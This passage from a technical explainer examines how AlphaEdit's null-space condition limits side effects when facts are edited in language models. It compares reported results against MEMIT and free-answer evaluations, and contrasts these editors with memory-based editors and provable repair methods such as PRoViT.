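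With real data, C rarely has eigenvalues that are exactly zero, so AlphaEdit treats small ones as zero. If the largest of these eigenvalues is τ, the squared changes over the recorded keys add up to at most τ‖ΔP‖². Preservation is therefore only approximate, and the bound weakens as edits accumulate and ΔP grows.

### What the null-space condition preserves

The condition, even when it holds exactly, covers only one layer's outputs on the recorded keys. If the recorded keys include those of every token in a passage, everything after the layer receives the same vectors as before, and the model's predictions on that passage do not change. If some tokens' keys are missing, the layer's outputs for those tokens can change, and later attention layers can spread the change to the rest of the passage.

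The condition does not cover new prompts. In the three-dimensional example, an unrelated prompt with the key (0, 0, 1) would receive the full change r, although nobody meant to edit it. A paraphrase of the edited fact with the key (1, 1, 0.5) would receive only half of r, which might not be enough to change the answer. Recording more keys protects more prompts but shrinks the null space, leaving less room for new facts.

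AlphaEdit protects earlier edits less strongly than the recorded keys, because it preserves them only through a penalty. Preserving them exactly would use up the null space, since each new fact with an independent key removes one dimension. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a layer's keys have 14,336 dimensions, so at most 14,336 independent keys could be fixed in that layer, counting those from both recorded text and edits.

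The condition resembles the limits that a decoupled repair can place on output changes at protected points. AlphaEdit sets the limit to zero and applies it to the edited layer's output instead of the final output. This makes the calculation possible for billions of weights, but the effect on the final answer is unproved for every prompt that was not recorded.

### Paraphrases, side effects and long series of edits

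In one test, AlphaEdit made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100. The edited model then assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one for 99 percent of the edited facts and 94 percent of their paraphrases. With MEMIT, the figures were about 66 and 65 percent. The null-space condition therefore made edits much more likely to survive later ones.

The edits still had side effects on neighboring facts, which have a different subject and should not change. The unedited model answered 89 percent of the test questions about these facts correctly, but this fell to 68 percent after editing with AlphaEdit and 52 percent with MEMIT. This loss does not violate the condition, because neighboring prompts produce keys that nobody recorded.

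These scores compare the probabilities of two given answers and do not require the model to write the right one. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested edited models by letting them answer questions freely. Single edits succeeded 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 96.8 percent in earlier reports. The earlier rates were higher mainly because those tests fed the model the correct answer word by word as it answered, which also revealed where the answer should end. The methods tested failed badly after only 1,000 successive edits.

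Other editors, including two that Nawas and colleagues describe, leave the existing weights unchanged. SERAC stores edits in a separate memory and trains a classifier to detect which inputs need one. Transformer-Patcher adds one neuron to the last layer for each mistake, which slows the model down as mistakes accumulate. Both resemble the patch networks of provable repair, but a patch such as PatchPro's acts on an exactly defined region, while SERAC's classifier can be wrong about which prompts an edit should affect.

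Editing methods designed for language models may not suit vision models. *Model Editing for Vision Transformers* found that vision transformers' predictions depend more on attention than on the feed-forward networks that most editing methods change. Its method therefore first identifies the attention heads most responsible for a wrong prediction.

### Editing compared with provable repair

| | Region repair | PRoViT | ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit |
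|---|---|---|---|
| What one specifies | Polytopes or boxes of inputs | A list of images and labels | Facts with a subject, relation and object |
| Guarantee | Correct on the whole region | Correct on the list | None for answers; AlphaEdit limits changes to one layer's recorded outputs |
| Scale | Mostly small networks and classifiers | About 306 million parameters | Billions of parameters |
| Known failures | Loose bounds, lost accuracy | No protection for other images; slow with many labels | Missed paraphrases, altered neighboring facts, collapse after many edits |

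For a finite list of prompts, the gap in guarantees is smaller than it appears in the table. Anyone can run an edited model on the listed prompts and keep the edit only if every answer is right. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token and runs in a fixed implementation, this check proves as much about those prompts as a linear program does. Nawas and colleagues count fine-tuning as provable repair when it continues until every listed image is correct. The linear program also finds a smallest change to the layer or, when there is no solution, proves that the layer has no repair.

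PRoViT's program could in principle also correct a language model's text, although its developers leave language tasks to future work. The output layer of a language model also computes one linear score per token. For each listed prompt, the program would require each token of the desired answer to score highest after the prompt and the answer's preceding tokens. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, it then writes the desired answer word for word. This assumes that the output weights are separate from the weights that turn input tokens into vectors. In some models the two share a matrix, and changing it would alter the hidden vectors too. The changed weights would also affect every other prompt, at every position, and the guarantee would not cover paraphrases of the listed prompts.
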